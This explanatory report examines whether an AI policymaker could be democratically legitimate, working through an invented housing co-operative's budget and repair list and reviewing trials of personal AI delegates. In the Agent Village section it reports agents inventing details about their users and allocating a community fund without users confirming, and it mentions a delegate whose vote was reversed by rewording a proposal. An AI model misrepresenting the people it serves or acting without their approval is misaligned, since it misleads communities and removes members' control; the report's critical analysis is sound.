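# Giving an AI system a democratically legitimate policymaking role in a community

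## What an AI policymaker is and what makes authority legitimate

An AI policymaker is an AI system with a continuing role in making or carrying out a community's collective decisions. The community might be a town, a housing co-operative or a large online forum. The system might only advise the people who decide, or it might settle some matters itself. Using a chatbot once to draft a notice doesn't count, because the role must be continuing. The system's work affects decisions that bind all members, including those who disagree. Whether such a role could be democratically legitimate is partly a question for political theorists, who have long asked what gives anyone the right to decide for a group. It is also a practical question, because Albania's government has already given an AI system, Diella, the title of minister.

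Governments also use AI less visibly, to help allocate resources, as Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues note in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Smaller bodies have reasons to be interested in AI too. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) states that neighbourhood associations and university boards, like national governments, often fail to reflect their members' values simply because they do not know the range of members' views.

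### Three functions

An AI policymaker can draw members' views together, communicate decisions to them, and help to divide what they hold in common.

Synthesis means turning what many members have said into a summary, a statement or a proposal. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) separates several easily confused operations that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, can perform. A model can summarise content. It can aggregate opinion on the summarised content, which requires a rule for how much each view counts. It can also predict which option a voter would prefer among options the voter has never seen. Each operation moves further from members' own words. Members can check a summary against the original comments, but they can only really check a predicted preference by asking the person.

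Communicating decisions means telling members what the community has decided, explaining why, and answering questions afterwards. An AI system can do this for decisions that people made entirely by themselves.

An AI system could help allocate resources in ways that range from estimating the cost of a few options to drafting a complete budget. This work requires value judgments as well as arithmetic. *Kami of the Commons* (Hu, 2026) describes a design workshop in Chiang Mai, Thailand, where one group imagined an AI system that would distribute a community's resources. The group found that the system would first have to settle what counts as a basic need, which varies from culture to culture. The workshop had fifteen participants and lasted three hours, and Hu presents it as a provocation. It shows what interested people foresaw, but it is not evidence of how such a system would behave.

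Hu started from the idea that every commons, a resource that a group shares and looks after, could have its own AI steward, called a *kami* after the Shinto spirits that inhabit particular places. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, uses the same word for a more modest system that runs on an ordinary laptop. Its memory and record of sources stay with the people it serves, and a contract requires it to be shut down when it is no longer needed.

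In both versions the steward belongs to one definite group, and *Resourced Authority* (2026) makes this a condition for a community to govern an AI agent. It must be clear who the community's members are, and the community must have the standing to authorise an agent. The agent's effects should matter but be reversible. The other conditions include real disagreement among the people affected, outcomes that somebody can verify, and repeated operation.

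### An invented co-operative

A housing co-operative could meet these conditions. This report uses an invented one as its worked example. It has 400 households, of which 240 are families and 160 are older residents. Its common budget is €100,000 a year, or €250 per household.

Families make up 60% of the households and older residents 40%. Suppose most families want a play area and most older residents want a second lift. If each group voted as a bloc on a simple-majority ballot, the families would win every time. They could decide how to spend all €100,000 every year without breaking any rule.

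### Five degrees of authority

What the co-operative would hand over depends more on the authority attached to the three functions than on the functions themselves. Five degrees of authority cover the possibilities.

| Degree | When the system's output takes effect | In the co-operative |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise | Never; people frame the options and decide | The system reports what households asked for, and how many asked for each thing |
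| Recommend | Never by itself; people may adopt, alter or ignore it | It proposes the lift before the play area, and the board writes the budget |
| Decide subject to ratification | Only after a human vote or signature | It draws up the whole budget, and the members' meeting votes yes or no |
| Decide within limits, subject to human reversal | At once, until people reverse it | It approves repairs below a set sum, and the board can cancel any of them |
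| Decide finally | At once, and no human body can undo it | It divides the €100,000, and neither board nor meeting can change the division |

When an AI moves from recommending decisions to making them subject to ratification, it takes over writing the decision. Board members who receive a recommendation still have to write the budget themselves, while a meeting that ratifies can only accept or reject the AI's budget. At the next step, the AI's decisions take effect even if nobody acts. An unratified budget lapses, but a repair order goes ahead even if the board hasn't looked at it. In a community of busy people, this may well be the largest step on the scale.

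Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, draw a similar line. Their framework tracks the transfer of power from a company or government to a democratic process, and at one level the output of that process takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it. The five degrees track power moving the other way, from a community towards a machine, so the levels of the two scales do not correspond exactly. The framework is still useful here because it allows one organisation to stand at different levels for different kinds of decision, and to make an arrangement binding for a limited period, such as two years. The co-operative could likewise let a system decide on small repairs but only summarise views on rents. Eva Erman, the political scientist interviewed in *Are public decisions made by artificial intelligence democratically okay?*, a page of the Swedish research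 institute IFFS, works from the hypothesis that legislation, policymaking and administration may each need different criteria of legitimacy, which matters to the arguments about delegation.

Ovadya and colleagues also distinguish the power to decide from the power to start a decision-making process and the power to settle how such processes run. The five degrees concern only the power to decide. A system that only summarises could still steer the co-operative if it also chose which questions to put to members. A system that makes the final decision on this year's budget might lose its mandate, the authority the community has granted it, before next year's budget is decided.

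A degree describes what the community permits, which may be far less than what the system can do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) bases its five-level scale on this distinction, with each level expressing how much accountability an organisation is willing to assume for an agent. But formal permission is an imperfect guide to influence. The same paper warns that an agent's advice can indirectly make people's decisions worse. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which classifies agents by the user's role, lists disengaged users and meaningless approvals as an open problem for agents whose users only approve their actions. If the co-operative's members ratify every budget without reading it, the system's decisions are formally subject to ratification but close to final in practice.

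### Legitimacy and the belief in it

A decision-maker is legitimate if it has the right to make binding decisions for a group. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that it has that right. In ordinary speech and much scholarship, people call both "legitimacy".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the descriptive use of "legitimacy" mainly to the sociologist Max Weber. For Weber, a regime is legitimate when its participants have faith in it, because it is old, because they believe in its rulers, or because they trust its legality. Weber thought this faith makes a social order more stable than self-interest or habit can. The normative use concerns whether a regime has the right to rule. On a widely held view, which the encyclopedia illustrates with the philosopher Joseph Raz, a body can claim that right and gain enough acquiescence to rule effectively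 without having it. Surveys and experiments that measure people's belief in a body's legitimacy cannot establish on their own that it has the right to rule.

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes an experiment suggesting that people's belief in a decision-maker's legitimacy can rise without any change in its authority. An AI interviewer collected people's personal experiences of policy topics, and an interactive display showed those experiences beside the predicted support for each policy. In a randomised trial with 181 participants, using the display raised perceived legitimacy, trust and understanding of other people's perspectives, even though every participant encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. Fulay is interested in losers' consent, the willingness of people who did not get their way to accept a result as fair, and a community has every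 reason to want more of it. But the display gives nobody a vote and does not change who authorised the decision-maker, so a body with no right to decide could use the same display and might well see the same gains.

A system can also be more legitimate than people believe. Suppose the 400 households adopt a system by a fair vote under their own rules and supervise it well, but a false rumour then spreads that a building contractor controls it. The rumour lowers the system's perceived legitimacy without changing its right to decide.

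Some theorists don't draw the division so sharply. David Beetham, whom the encyclopedia quotes, argued against Weber that a power relationship is legitimate because "it can be justified in terms of their beliefs", meaning the beliefs of the people subject to it, and not because those people believe it is legitimate. On this view, legitimacy depends on the community's own standards, but members can still be wrong about whether an arrangement meets them. Suppose the co-operative's members hold that every household counts equally, but the system has been giving long comments more weight than short ones without anyone noticing. The members may be content with the arrangement even though it violates their own standards.

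Most accounts also distinguish legitimacy from justice. John Rawls held that legitimacy requires less than justice does, so an institution can be legitimate but unjust. On his view, an older resident could think the budget unfair and still accept that the co-operative had the right to adopt it. Other philosophers, however, define legitimacy as a minimum of justice.

### Input, throughput and output

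Political scientists often classify the possible sources of a decision-maker's right to decide using two terms from Fritz Scharpf and a third from Vivien Schmidt. Scharpf (1998) writes in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* that a legitimating argument has to establish a moral duty to obey collective decisions even when they conflict with one's own preferences. He takes two grounds for that duty from Abraham Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. Input legitimacy corresponds to government *by* the people, which means that decisions should come from the members' authentic preferences. Output legitimacy corresponds to government *for* the people, which means that decisions should serve the members' common interest and deal with problems that they cannot solve separately. A government that serves the people must also prevent a majority from abusing its power over a minority and office holders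 from serving themselves.

Lincoln's phrase treats "the people" as a single body, which Scharpf saw as a problem because people's preferences can diverge. When they do, a community can seek consensus, which gives everyone a reason to comply but may block any effective solution, or it can let the majority rule. Scharpf argues that majority rule, when justified by input alone, works only if the majority's preferences include some concern for the minority's welfare. In the co-operative, then, a vote of 240 to 160 would not by itself give the older residents a duty to accept a budget with nothing in it for them.

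Scharpf was writing about states. He notes that self-governing associations have much weaker powers over their members and depend on voluntary compliance or the state's law. A household can in principle leave a co-operative, which lowers the stakes, though moving home is much harder than leaving an online forum.

Input and output legitimacy leave out the "black box" of the governing process between them. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) proposed throughput legitimacy to fill the gap. It depends on whether the process is efficient, transparent and open to consultation with the people, and whether those who decide are accountable. The journal version of the paper adds inclusiveness. *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt, 2019) concludes that good throughput cannot replace input or output legitimacy, but that legitimacy cannot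 do without it.

For the co-operative's budget, input legitimacy depends on whether all 400 households could put their views forward and whether those views shaped the result. Throughput legitimacy depends on how the system condensed those views and whether members could inspect and question the steps. Output legitimacy depends on whether the spending benefited the households, both the 160 and the 240. The categories overlap somewhat, as Schmidt concedes for the European Union. For example, members' comments are input and condensing them is throughput, so a summary that drops a minority's view damages both.

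People may want a say mainly for the results it brings. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants earned money at a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax. The tax went to organisations on a list of ten, and by default the recipient was random. Participants could pay part of their earnings to move to a regime in which their votes counted. Depending on the regime, the most popular organisation took everything, the top three shared the money, or each organisation received money in proportion to its votes. The more influence a regime offered, the more participants would pay for it and the more faithfully they paid the tax. Most also expected, correctly, that they would find other people's choices acceptable. Engel concludes that they sought input as a means to output. The researchers had chosen the list so that most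 students would like some of the organisations on it. A community split over a lift and a play area is a harder case, because giving one group a say can disadvantage the other.

### Accountability

Accountability is one part of throughput, and people often use the word for almost any virtue in government. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it more narrowly, in a way that a community can check, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

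The forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. It need not be the actor's principal (the person or body the actor works for), since a court can judge officials who do not work for it. Consequences include fines, dismissal, a veto and damaging publicity. A body other than the forum may impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes a failure and parliament acts on it. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, because otherwise, he argues, the actor is merely providing information.

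Transparency is therefore not enough for accountability. If the co-operative published every step of the system's work on its website, members could scrutinise it, but no particular body would be responsible for doing so. Consultation is not enough either, because it gathers views before a decision, while accountability concerns what someone has already done. The co-operative would have accountability in Bovens's sense if, for example, a members' committee received a yearly account of how the budget was decided, could demand answers about it, and could overturn the division or end the arrangement if the answers were poor.

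## How the role differs from a personal assistant's

A household in the co-operative has a leaking bathroom ceiling and wants it repaired first. It could ask a personal assistant, an AI system that serves one person's aims on that person's instructions, or the co-operative's AI policymaker, which keeps the repair list for all 400 households. The same language model could run both systems, but they should answer the request differently.

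### One request, two roles

The assistant has one principal, the household, and should help it make the strongest honest case, with photographs of the damage and the date of the first complaint. The policymaker's principal is the whole co-operative, and its members disagree about whose repair matters most. Suppose 30 households are waiting, the contractor completes one repair a day, and this household is twentieth in line. Moving it to the front makes the 19 households ahead of it wait a day longer. The assistant can mostly leave those 19 to look after themselves, provided it doesn't lie to get ahead of them, but the policymaker has to weigh their claims too.

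*Aligned with Whom?* (2022) describes this contrast as one between direct and social alignment. A system is directly aligned if it is consistent with its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of society at large, which means counting its effects on other people. An assistant that got the household to the front by exaggerating the leak would be directly aligned but socially misaligned.

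The assistant should therefore be loyal to its household, but the policymaker must not favour any household out of loyalty. The policymaker could still put this household first because water is running into a light fitting, as long as it would do the same for anyone else. It could not do so because the household writes well or asks often. Good writing will soon be a poor guide to need anyway. If all 30 waiting households have assistants that write persuasive letters, the co-operative will need other evidence, such as a visit from the caretaker.

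Suppose the household's child has asthma, which the damp makes worse. The assistant should keep this confidential unless the household wants to use it. The policymaker must also meet the requirement of publicity, which means giving the reasons for a public decision to the people it binds. Telling the other households why they are waiting would expose the child, but refusing would leave them unable to tell a medical priority from a favour. The co-operative could publish the rule that a documented health risk moves a repair up the list, along with the number of households that qualified, and let one trusted officer check the evidence. This would protect the diagnosis reasonably well, although neighbours may still guess it.

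If its assistant suggests waiting a month, the household can ignore the advice and ring a plumber that afternoon. But if the policymaker has the authority to order the list and puts the household twentieth, the household has to wait, even if the system has misjudged the leak. It can only try to persuade somebody who has the power to change the list. The household therefore can't filter out the policymaker's mistakes before they do harm, as it can with an assistant's.

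Leaving an AI policymaker is also much harder than leaving a personal assistant. A dissatisfied user can close an account and open another elsewhere, so the assistant's provider has a reason to keep users content. A household that loses faith in the policymaker would have to move out of the community. Since few will do that, the pressure on the system has to come from inside the community, through votes, appeals and the power to end the arrangement.

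### Standards that belong to a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should meet the normative standards of its social role, the standards by which people judge whether someone in that role is doing it well. They reject the view that a personal assistant and a policymaker should both satisfy people's preferences and differ only in how many people they have to satisfy.

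Zhi-Xuan and colleagues begin their argument with a single user. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, and the results change with time, context and company. They cannot rank some options at all. When someone's preferences change or conflict, a system designed to satisfy them needs another standard to decide which ones count. The researchers point out that developers already rely on such a standard. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, raters compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones the raters choose. The raters mostly judge whether an answer is good of its kind, meaning helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than report what they want for their own lives.

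The paper's ideal general-purpose assistant does not presume to know what its user wants. It helps the user make hard choices while staying agnostic about which option is best. It respects the user's values, which can matter more than an immediate request, and leaves room for those values to change. It also respects other people, so it would refuse to help a household harm a neighbour.

This ideal does not extend easily to a system that serves many people whose values conflict. The traditional answer is to aggregate their preferences, and its main theoretical support is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person's preferences, and the system's too, obey the axioms of expected utility theory, so that a numerical utility function can represent them, and that everyone shares the same beliefs. Suppose also that whenever everybody prefers one outcome to another, the system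 does as well. Then the system's utility for an outcome x must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal. Suppose the play area is worth f to each of the co-operative's 240 families, the second lift is worth e to each of its 160 older households, and neither group cares about the other's project. With equal weights, the play area scores 240f and the lift 160e, so the lift wins if e is more than 1.5 times f. But the theorem provides no common unit for comparing a family's gain with an older resident's, which is what the two groups disagree about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think such comparisons need a moral justification that utility theory cannot supply. They also warn that the preferences a system collects may match neither people's welfare nor their considered judgement of what is right.

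Their alternative is contractualist. The people affected negotiate standards for each kind of system, and each standard needs a justification that none of them could reasonably reject. The households might agree that repairs with a risk to health come first, then failures of heating or water, then the oldest requests. They can accept that order without agreeing on how to compare one household's welfare with another's.

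The argument explains well how, in the repair request, an assistant that pleads for its household and a policymaker that is unmoved by the pleading can both be behaving properly. But the policymaker's role is much less settled than the assistant's. People know roughly what a good human assistant does, while they have several conflicting models for someone who manages common affairs. A judge should not discuss the leak in private with one household, but voters expect an elected representative to take up a constituent's case. A civil servant would apply the board's rules even after concluding that they were foolish. Until the co-operative chooses among these models, telling the system to meet the standards of its role gives it little guidance.

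The argument is weaker where the households cannot agree on standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system could follow the norms people would agree to if they bargained. This is a sensible way to fill gaps in an existing agreement, but a poor source of authority. Older residents who never accepted a rule have good grounds to complain if they are bound by it only because a model calculated that they would have accepted it. The paper also suggests that each party could run its own system, which works when the systems do little harm to other people. That condition fails for a shared repair list, because moving one request up delays someone else's.

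### A delegate for every household

Several writers nevertheless favour a version of that second suggestion, in which each member would have a personal delegate, an AI agent that speaks, ranks options or votes on their behalf in a collective decision. Together, the delegates might do the common policymaker's work.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed personal voting agents in 2026, when writing about democratic systems in general and decentralised autonomous organisations, which are online bodies whose members vote on shared funds and rules. According to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*, he thinks their core weakness is that members lack the attention to follow every decision, which a personal agent could do on their behalf. He calls the alternative, "AI becomes the government", dystopian, because it would produce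 rubbish while AI is weak and disaster once AI is strong. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* defends a similar principle, that AI in democratic settings should empower individuals and spread power out rather than automate a central authority's decisions.

Some delegates would be digital twins, models built from data about a person to reproduce what that person might say or do. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) makes the democratic case for them. Parties offer voters bundles of policies because nobody has time to judge every policy separately, so a voter who likes one party's tax policy and another's education policy has to compromise. A twin could reduce the work of judging policies enough for citizens to express a preference on each one.

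Gudiño-Rosero tested the idea on data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers had chosen between random pairs drawn from 67 policies in the two main candidates' programmes. Six language models, fine-tuned on some of these choices, predicted the others more accurately than assuming that every volunteer prefers the policies of the candidate on their own side. Adding the models' predictions to a random sample of the choices also gave a better estimate of what the whole group wanted than the sample alone. The party-line assumption is a weak baseline, and the models, which included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are long out of date. The result shows that twins can capture more than party loyalty, but it doesn't show how accurate a twin built on a current model would be.

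Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It* describes a more recent trial, in which a political scientist built a delegate on Claude Opus 4.5 from a statement of personal views about corporate governance. Given a contentious shareholder proposal about Microsoft and human rights, the delegate recommended the vote its owner would have cast, and for the owner's reasons. But within about ten minutes, the owner found a way to rewrite the proposal that reversed the recommendation. This was one person's test of one proposal. Still, in a co-operative where households used such delegates, whoever drafted a proposal would have a motive to write it to persuade the delegates instead of the households.

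Uneven accuracy would be harder to notice. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) argues that delegates could vote as small investors would if they had far more time and knowledge, but warns that the predictions may be better for some groups than for others. If the co-operative's delegates voted correctly for 90% of its 240 families and 75% of its 160 older households, they would misrepresent 24 families and 40 older households, so the smaller group would suffer more errors.

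### The Agent Village trial

In June 2026 the organisers of Edge Esmeralda, a month-long temporary village in Northern California, gave participants personal AI agents to see what would happen when many of them shared a community. Kosters, Law and Vendrov (2026) report on their own experiment in *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*. They decided against a single central AI for the village because they wanted people to feel that the agent was theirs. Each agent had its own memory and could read the calendar, book its user into events and negotiate with other people's agents.

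By the end there were 239 agents, and participants had sent them 4,866 recorded messages. At first people mostly asked practical questions, such as where dinner was. The agents also looked for people their users might want to meet. The matching service identified 9,688 possible connections from 505 wishes participants expressed. It proposed 572 of these to the people concerned, who accepted 147. For the accepted matches, the median time was 4.9 seconds for the agents' negotiation and 20 hours from discovery to agreement by both people.

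Some agents moved from assisting people to representing them. They wrote 469 posts on a public forum, where they worked on a constitution for the village. AI personas that residents had created also allocated a small community fund, without those residents confirming the result.

The agents also made things up about the people they served. One early tester received a summary of themselves containing details they could not trace to any source, and other agents attributed invented ideas to their users. Kosters and colleagues do not count these errors, so their frequency is unknown. The harm depends on the agent's role. A user who reads a false summary from an assistant can correct or dismiss it. If a delegate repeats the same invention in a budget discussion, the community treats it as that household's opinion, and the household may never find out.

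The other failure could happen even if every agent understood its user correctly. The hosted agents all drew on a shared supply of credits that paid for their language models, and they exhausted it by each serving their own users. *Aligned with Whom?* distinguishes cases where operators break existing social norms from cases where those norms don't cover a harm created by new AI capabilities. The village looks like the second case. Attention also ran short. After one talk, four or five people messaged Vendrov to arrange a meeting, and the scheduling itself became a burden. Kosters and colleagues conclude that aligning agents with individuals does not automatically align them with the community, and that somebody has to govern what the agents share.

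The trial cannot show that a common system would have done better, because the village didn't have one. The participants were also unusually keen on technology. The organisers want to compare purely personal agents with a central coordinator, and with a layered design in which some agents oversee groups of others.

### Habermolt

Most of the village's agents were assistants that occasionally acted as delegates. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) studied a public website they had built only for delegates, where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent users. The process is a cycle of representation, aggregation and revision.

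To represent its user, an agent first interviews them and writes what it learns into a text memory. On a schedule the user sets, it then looks through open deliberations, joins those for which its memory seems sufficient, and writes a short opinion. The user can also send the agent to a particular deliberation, in which case it conducts a new interview on that topic.

Aggregation produces one consensus statement. Any agent can propose a candidate statement, and every agent ranks all the candidates. The site then applies the Schulze method, a voting rule under which a statement wins if it beats every other one head to head. If no statement does because the majorities form a cycle, the rule compares the strength of the chains of victories linking the statements. When somebody adds a new statement, the site places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents return and move it.

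Users can correct their agent's work by editing the memory, the opinion, the ranking and any statement it has proposed, and the site immediately recalculates the winner. A weekly email shows each user the recent action that an AI judge has scored as most likely to misrepresent them.

At the time of the study, the site had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions, and each part of the cycle had run into problems. Low and colleagues scored how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, with higher scores meaning more similar. Opinions that agents wrote on their own from memory averaged 0.745, and those based on a topic-specific interview averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with "Technical safety governance is". Opinions were no more distinctive when agents had longer memories, or when users ran their agents elsewhere,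 presumably on a wider range of models (an average of 0.747). Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who sit through an interview may differ from those who don't, but the pattern suggests that models fall back on their own defaults when they lack information about their users. Four hundred delegates built on a few models could therefore report a consensus that the households do not share.

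Interviews can distort views too. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, give the example of a proposed ban on social media for under-15s. A parent leans towards the ban when the agent asks about children's mental health, and against it when the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

To study aggregation, Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement, using data from ten deliberations, with two AI judges evaluating the results. The judges rated the site's own method the most representative, but its statements scored 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being concrete enough to act on. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The researchers see a trade-off between being specific and being representative, since naming a deadline or a responsible person gives somebody a reason to object. The size of this trade-off is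 uncertain. Among verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the statements was reversed, one judge found the specific statement more representative than a plain summary for 26% of agents, and the other for 87%. The researchers did not ask any users whether the statements represented them.

Revision was the weakest part. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 had ever revised one. At that rate, about 35 of the co-operative's 400 households would correct their delegate. Some of the other users may have been satisfied with what their agents submitted. Low and Duys also suggest that people don't bother to check when the outcome will change nothing, so they might check more if a real budget were at stake. But the delegates are meant for people who lack the time to take part, and checking a delegate also takes time.

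Changing an agent's memory also corrects less than users might expect, because it affects only what the agent writes in future. To correct earlier opinions, the user has to find and edit each one, which takes more work the more the agent has done for them. The site can't distinguish edits that correct the agent's mistakes from edits made because the user has changed their mind.

### Predicting a vote and holding a mandate

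Better models might remove many of these errors. But Low and Duys acknowledge the objection that an agent can know a person's preferences without having a mandate from that person, which would apply even to a twin that always predicted its household's vote correctly. A neighbour may know how the household with the leak would vote, but that doesn't entitle the neighbour to fill in its ballot. The household could grant a delegate that right, say for repairs below a set sum, for one year, and could withdraw it at any time. The delegate's mandate would then come from that grant, however accurate its predictions were.

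Predicting people's views also leaves out what they gain by taking part. Kosters and colleagues worry that a person with an agent to represent them will read fewer proposals, hear fewer opposing arguments and revise fewer views. An older resident might arrive at a meeting opposed to the play area and change her mind after hearing from the parents. She would not have done so if a twin had gone in her place and accurately reported her earlier view. Low and Duys reply that delegates are for decisions in which most people already take no part. This is a good defence of using delegates for the many small decisions that nobody turns up for, but a weaker one for the annual budget, where a delegate might replace people who would otherwise have come.

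Even accurate delegates with proper mandates could not fully replace a common policymaker. Habermolt's operators already play a small part of this role. They chose the voting rule and decided where a new statement goes in the rankings of absent agents. They also have to stop one person from entering several agents, a form of cheating that Low and Duys expect. In the co-operative, 30 delegates could argue for 30 different repairs, but only one repair can come first. Some person or system still has to keep the list under a rule that favours none of the delegates, and that person or system has the duties of impartiality and publicity. Delegates can give the common decision-maker better information and reduce how much it has to guess.

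### When advice becomes an instruction

A cautious community might keep the shared system as an adviser, which people could ignore as freely as they ignore a personal assistant. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, show how people can lose that freedom even if the rules don't change. They interviewed 16 people in the United States who used AI systems at work, and found that the systems had three roles.

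In healthcare, the AI was an assistant that suggested diagnoses or flagged anomalies, and doctors overrode it as a normal part of their job. In finance, it was an arbiter that approved or refused loans, and bank staff had to explain refusals they had not made and often did not understand. In the third group, including restaurant-style shift work, recruitment and marketing, it was a manager whose output set the expected course of action.

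Some of these managers only made recommendations. Lee and colleagues classed a system as a manager if the organisation expected people to follow its output and to justify any departure from it. People could follow the recommendation without explaining why, but a recruiting director said, "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team."

The co-operative's board could easily end up in the same position. It receives a recommended order for 30 repairs late in a long meeting. The board can adopt the list with one vote, but to move the leaking ceiling from twentieth to first, it has to give 19 households a reason for their extra day's wait. On paper the system still only recommends, but after a year of such meetings it would in effect set the order. Board members would still answer for it, much like the bank staff. Lee and colleagues call this accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning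 that people remain accountable for outcomes after authority over those outcomes has shifted to the AI.

People need different information from an AI system depending on its role. A doctor wants an explanation that helps check the system's suggestion. A bank clerk wants one to pass on to the customer, including what would change the answer. Workers managed by a system want to see patterns, like the crew member who wondered why the same colleague was always at the same station. A household might accept being twentieth on the repair list once and still want to know whether older residents' repairs usually come after families'. It could learn that from a year's worth of lists, but not from an explanation of a single decision.

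Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common the shift is, and each role involved a different kind of work, which may explain some of the contrast. Board members also have more freedom than employees because they can change their own procedures. The co-operative could require the board to give a reason for adopting a list as well as for altering one, though this would soon stop helping if the board gave the same stock reason every month. Alternatively, the system could offer two defensible orders so that neither is the default.

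## Which decisions a community may hand to an AI

A housing co-operative that can give an AI system any of five degrees of authority must decide which degree suits managing its repair list and which suits deciding an eviction. Political theorists have one main argument for giving an AI system more authority over such decisions and several for giving it less. Most of them write about states, but a co-operative that can evict its members has some of a state's power.

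### The case from results

The case for handing decisions over appeals to output legitimacy and runs as follows:

1. A decision-maker has the right to decide to the extent that its decisions protect people's rights and promote their welfare.
2. Elected people often decide worse than they could, because they need votes.
3. An AI system has no seat to keep, and it can take more information into account.
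4. Therefore, wherever an AI system would decide better than elected people, it has the better claim to decide.

A board member who wants to be re-elected may put off the second lift, even if she believes older residents need it more than families need a play area, because families have 240 votes and older households have only 160. An AI policymaker would not be motivated by re-election.

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, argues that if AI systems become as good at forming policy as the argument assumes, government by AI could in theory be more legitimate and efficient and offer better means of participation. According to a University of Oslo summary, the defence also depends on conditions about control and about setting society's direction. Sætra adds that if human involvement in politics really matters to people, opponents of government by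 AI may need stronger arguments for that involvement than they have now.

In a more cautious version of the case, people still choose the goals and the AI system works out how to reach them. Members must be able to understand the issues the system handles, control which issues it receives, and challenge its output. This version is much easier to accept, but it supports only making AI part of democratic government, not replacing that government.

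The philosopher David Estlund denies that being better at making decisions gives someone the right to make them. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies this objection to AI, arguing that superior knowledge makes someone an expert but does not by itself show that they should be in charge. If a retired surveyor in the co-operative would rank repairs better than the board does, the board has an excellent reason to ask for her advice, but she has no right to give the contractor orders.

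The first premise also needs a standard of success that people on both sides of a dispute can accept. Repairs more or less have one, since everybody wants dry ceilings and no accidents. There is no such standard for the budget, because households that disagree about the lift and the play area disagree about what a good result would be. A system's record could therefore show that it orders repairs better than the board, but not that it chooses better between the lift and the play area.

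In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher also argues against judging legitimacy by results alone, because that might mean approving of cruelty to witnesses whenever it made a decision more accurate. Procedure alone is not enough either, since a respectful procedure can lead to terrible decisions. Danaher counts both, so good results strengthen a decision-maker's claim to legitimacy but do not establish it on their own.

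### Taking part in what nobody can follow

Danaher thinks that algorithms can improve public decisions, and worries about what people lose in exchange. He uses the word "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so shape what the people in that system can do. Nobody has to hand over power formally for this to happen. His argument against it comes down to this:

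1. A procedure for making binding decisions is legitimate only if the people it binds can take part in it and understand it.
2. Some algorithms rely on factors too complex for anyone to explain in human language.
3. People can't meaningfully take part in reasoning that they can't follow.
4. Therefore, a community that relies on such algorithms puts the legitimacy of its decisions at risk, even if the decisions are good.

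Danaher separates this worry about opacity from the more familiar worry that organisations collect people's data in secret. Telling every household exactly which data the co-operative's system used would end the secrecy, but the households might understand the results no better.

Keeping a person involved doesn't solve the problem by itself. Danaher borrows a distinction from the debate about military drones between a human "in the loop", without whose command the system cannot act, and a human "on the loop", who can override a system that acts by itself. If the co-operative's system orders repairs and the board can reverse its orders, the board is on the loop. But if the board can't find out why the system ranked the leaking ceiling twentieth, it has little basis for changing the ranking. Danaher is pessimistic about a solution, arguing that it would be morally undesirable to resist these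 systems and that it's hard to accommodate them without giving up human control and understanding.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply to this argument, holds that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations towards the public. If this is correct, the co-operative should first list what it owes its members, such as a hearing and the correction of errors, and then check whether an opaque system would deprive them of any of it. The answer could easily be different for a repair list than for an eviction.

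The philosopher Joseph Raz also allows for authorities whose reasoning people cannot follow. In his view, an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do, and they can judge this from its record. But Rost points out that people must still be able to assess the record for themselves. The households could do that for repairs, because they would notice if a burst pipe waited while the contractor fixed cupboard doors. They would find it much harder to assess a 20-year investment plan before it was too late to change it.

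### Reasons that members can check

Danaher's argument is about members who take part in making decisions. A closely related argument, from publicity, is about members as the people who have to live with them. The officials who carry out a community's decisions have their authority because they serve what the community decided. Members can tell whether officials are doing so only if they can see the officials' reasons. On this argument, an AI system that applies a community's rules is legitimate only if it meets three conditions:

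1. Its decisions serve the ends that the community has democratically chosen.
2. Reasons connect each decision to those ends and to the facts of the particular case.
3. The people subject to the decision, and others with a stake in it, can obtain those reasons and understand them.

Accuracy helps meet only the first condition. Machine learning, in which a system learns patterns from past examples, makes the second harder to meet. The police may fine a driver because she broke the speed limit, but not because she drives a model of car whose owners often speed. Similarly, a system trained on the co-operative's past repairs might give the leaking bathroom low priority because leaks reported from the ground floor have rarely been serious. The household could reasonably complain that it was judged by other people's leaks, even if its own also turned out to be minor.

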